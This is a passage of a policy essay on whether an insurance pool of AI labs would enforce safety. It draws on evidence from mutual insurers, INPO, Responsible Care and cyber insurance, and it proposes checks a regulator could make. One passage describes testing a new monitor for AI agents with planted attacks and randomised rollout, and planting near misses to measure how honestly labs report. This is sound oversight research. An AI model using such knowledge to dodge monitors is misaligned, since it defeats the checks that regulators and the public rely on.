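If mutuals are better at prevention, their customers should have fewer accidents than similar customers of investor-owned insurers. Most of the research doesn't measure this. In a 1993 study of American property and liability insurers, Joan Lamm-Tennant and Laura Starks found that investor-owned companies had more variable losses than mutuals and did more of their business in riskier lines and states. Mutuals seem to choose steadier risks, but this doesn't show that they make their customers more careful.

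Evidence from the nuclear industry can't settle this either, because a mutual insures reactors for damage to the plant while a commercial pool insures the same reactors for harm to the public. Following the same customers when their insurer changes owners would be more informative. For example, Berkshire Hathaway bought New York's largest doctors' mutual in 2018. If claims against the mutual's doctors then rose compared with claims against similar doctors elsewhere, the change in ownership would be a likely reason.

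Trout also gives insurers' inspectors and engineers much of the credit for halving American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers clearly liable. But the economic historian Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose in states that adopted such laws. Miners worked in small groups underground, where their employers could hardly supervise them. Liability and insurance seem to work better where somebody can watch what people do, which is a bad sign for a pool whose members want to keep their work secret.

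### A safety club without penalties

American chemical companies began a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of their trade association had to accept codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. At first the association had no outside inspections and didn't expel members for breaking the codes.

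In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories report to the government. Members improved no faster than the others, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

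Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this. They found in 2013 that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme, but in a companion paper they found that members had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that a big explosion harms the whole industry's reputation, while slightly higher routine emissions mostly go unnoticed. That would be good news for an AI pool, which would deal with catastrophes. However, companies chose whether to join the programme, and the statistical methods both papers used to account for this can be wrong.

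### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff, the critics of AI insurance mentioned earlier, conclude that cyber insurance has done little to improve its customers' security. For years insurers relied on long questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Some insurers' responses to attacks may have made security worse. Trout describes insurers providing lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which gave the company less chance to learn what had gone wrong.

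Trout thinks cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on particular protections. They became much stricter after ransomware caused them heavy losses around 2020. Ransom payments fell in 2022 but reached a record in 2023, according to the analysis company Chainalysis, so the 2022 fall doesn't show that the insurers succeeded. Trout also points out that insurers now make steady profits on this cover, but profit is poor evidence of better security because insurers can also make money by raising prices or excluding losses.

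The insurers improved after losing money on thousands of claims. An AI pool is supposed to act before its first large claim, so its members can't rely on losses to learn which precautions work.

### Why a clean record proves little

In the running example of four labs, the precaution cuts each lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. Over ten years, that raises one lab's chance of avoiding a catastrophe only from about 95 to 97 percent. The table gives the figures for the whole pool.

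| Period | Chance of no catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution | If all four labs take it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 94 percent | 96 percent |
| 10 years | 82 percent | 89 percent |

Suppose a regulator initially thinks the pool's inspections are equally likely to have no effect or to achieve the full cut. Three years without a catastrophe should raise its confidence that they achieve the full cut from 50 to 51 percent, and ten years should raise it to 52 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take more than 360 years without a catastrophe.

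A catastrophe is stronger evidence, but not conclusive. If one happened in the first three years, the regulator's confidence should fall from 50 to about 38 percent. (An investigation might lower it much further, for example by finding that the pool had ignored a warning.)

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a regulator can learn more from them, but the number reported can rise because labs are becoming more honest. Inspectors can allow for this by secretly planting harmless near misses and counting how many the labs report. Suppose the labs report 40 real near misses and 20 of 50 planted ones in the first year, then 90 real ones and 40 of 50 planted ones in the second, while use of their models doubles. The true number of near misses was then about 100 in the first year and 112 in the second, so the rate per use fell by 44 percent even though reports more than doubled. This assumes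 that real near misses are as easy to notice as planted ones.

The pool can also arrange a fair comparison in advance. If it wants to add a new monitor to 40 products that use AI agents, it can choose 20 at random to get the monitor first and then run the same planted attacks against all 40. If the first group stops 80 percent of the attacks and the second stops 60 percent, the monitor probably explains the difference. Nobody ran this kind of comparison with INPO or the shipowners' clubs, which is partly why their effects are still disputed. The method can test only the dangers that somebody has thought to plant.

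### A test for the first three years

A regulator therefore has to judge a young pool mainly by its conduct. The pool's charter should list the signs below before the pool starts operating, so that nobody can later pick only the favorable ones.

| What to check | Sign that the pool enforces safety | Sign that it protects its members |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | It has imposed and collected surcharges | Inspectors find faults, but nobody pays |
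| Releases | A lab has delayed a model because the pool required it | Every model comes out on the planned date |
| Standards | They go beyond the law, and members had to change to meet them | They describe what members already did |
| Incidents | The government gets prompt reports of all serious ones | Reports stay inside the pool |
| Inspection reports | The regulator can read and keep them | They are sealed |
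| Liability | The pool publishes the figures behind its position | It lobbies for limits and keeps the figures secret |
| Newcomers | It admits qualified applicants or gives reasons that survive an appeal | It refuses or delays the members' competitors |

These signs can be much more informative than a clean record. Suppose a pool that takes enforcement seriously has an 80 percent chance of imposing a surcharge within three years, and one that mainly protects its members has a 20 percent chance. A single surcharge should then raise the regulator's confidence that the pool is serious from 50 to 80 percent. These percentages are guesses. A pool that knows the regulator is looking for surcharges could also impose a small one for show, so a surcharge should count only if it costs the lab more than the lab saved by breaking the rule.

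A lack of penalties could also mean that every lab behaved well. INPO gives 10 to 15 percent of plants one of its lower grades, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that an honest inspector finds a serious fault in 10 percent of inspections. At that rate, if the pool inspects each of four labs once a year, there is a 28 percent chance that all 12 inspections over three years find no serious fault. If it inspects each lab four times a year, it makes 48 inspections, and the chance falls below 1 percent. Finding no serious faults in 48 inspections would suggest that the inspectors are too lenient, unless outside testers also find nothing.

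A lab whose model isn't ready can easily get credit for caution by announcing that it is waiting for the pool's approval. Each lab should therefore give the regulator its planned release date, in confidence, before the inspection begins. One delay that costs a lab hundreds of millions of dollars is stronger evidence of the pool's influence than several that cost it nothing. But a pool shouldn't have to delay a safe model to show that it works, so the regulator should also look at cases where inspectors recommended a delay and the board refused.

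To judge the pool's standards, somebody has to record what the labs were doing before the pool began. If the pool publishes 30 rules and all four labs already followed 28 of them, only the other two can have changed what the labs do. The regulator should ask how much those two cost to follow and whether planted attacks now fail more often.

Newcomers may choose not to join a pool. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers in April 2026, according to Camacho. One company said it was too early to commit, and another hoped to join that year. From the membership list alone, a regulator might wrongly conclude that INPO had shut the others out, so a regulator assessing a pool should talk to companies that didn't apply as well as those the pool rejected.

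The test should also cover the regulator's own staffing. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's, and has defended plans for fewer public inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections may be reasonable for an industry with decades of published safety data, but similar cuts in an AI pool's third year would remove the people best placed to notice that the pool was failing.

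The pool should also have to estimate its losses from disasters that haven't happened. The federal government already requires insurers to do this for hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) proposes that it do the same for severe AI risks. A regulator could give the pool and several outside insurers the same scenario, such as a stolen model attacking a power grid, and compare their estimates. If the pool's estimate were a tenth of the others', the pool would have to explain the difference.

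The results will probably be mixed. A pool might impose surcharges and report incidents promptly while lobbying hard for a cap on damages. The regulator shouldn't give these signs equal weight. Sealed reports are the most serious failure, because without them nobody outside the pool can check whether the penalties, delays and standards are real. If a pool still keeps its reports from the regulator after three years, the government should stop accepting its policies as proof of insurance until it hands over the reports.
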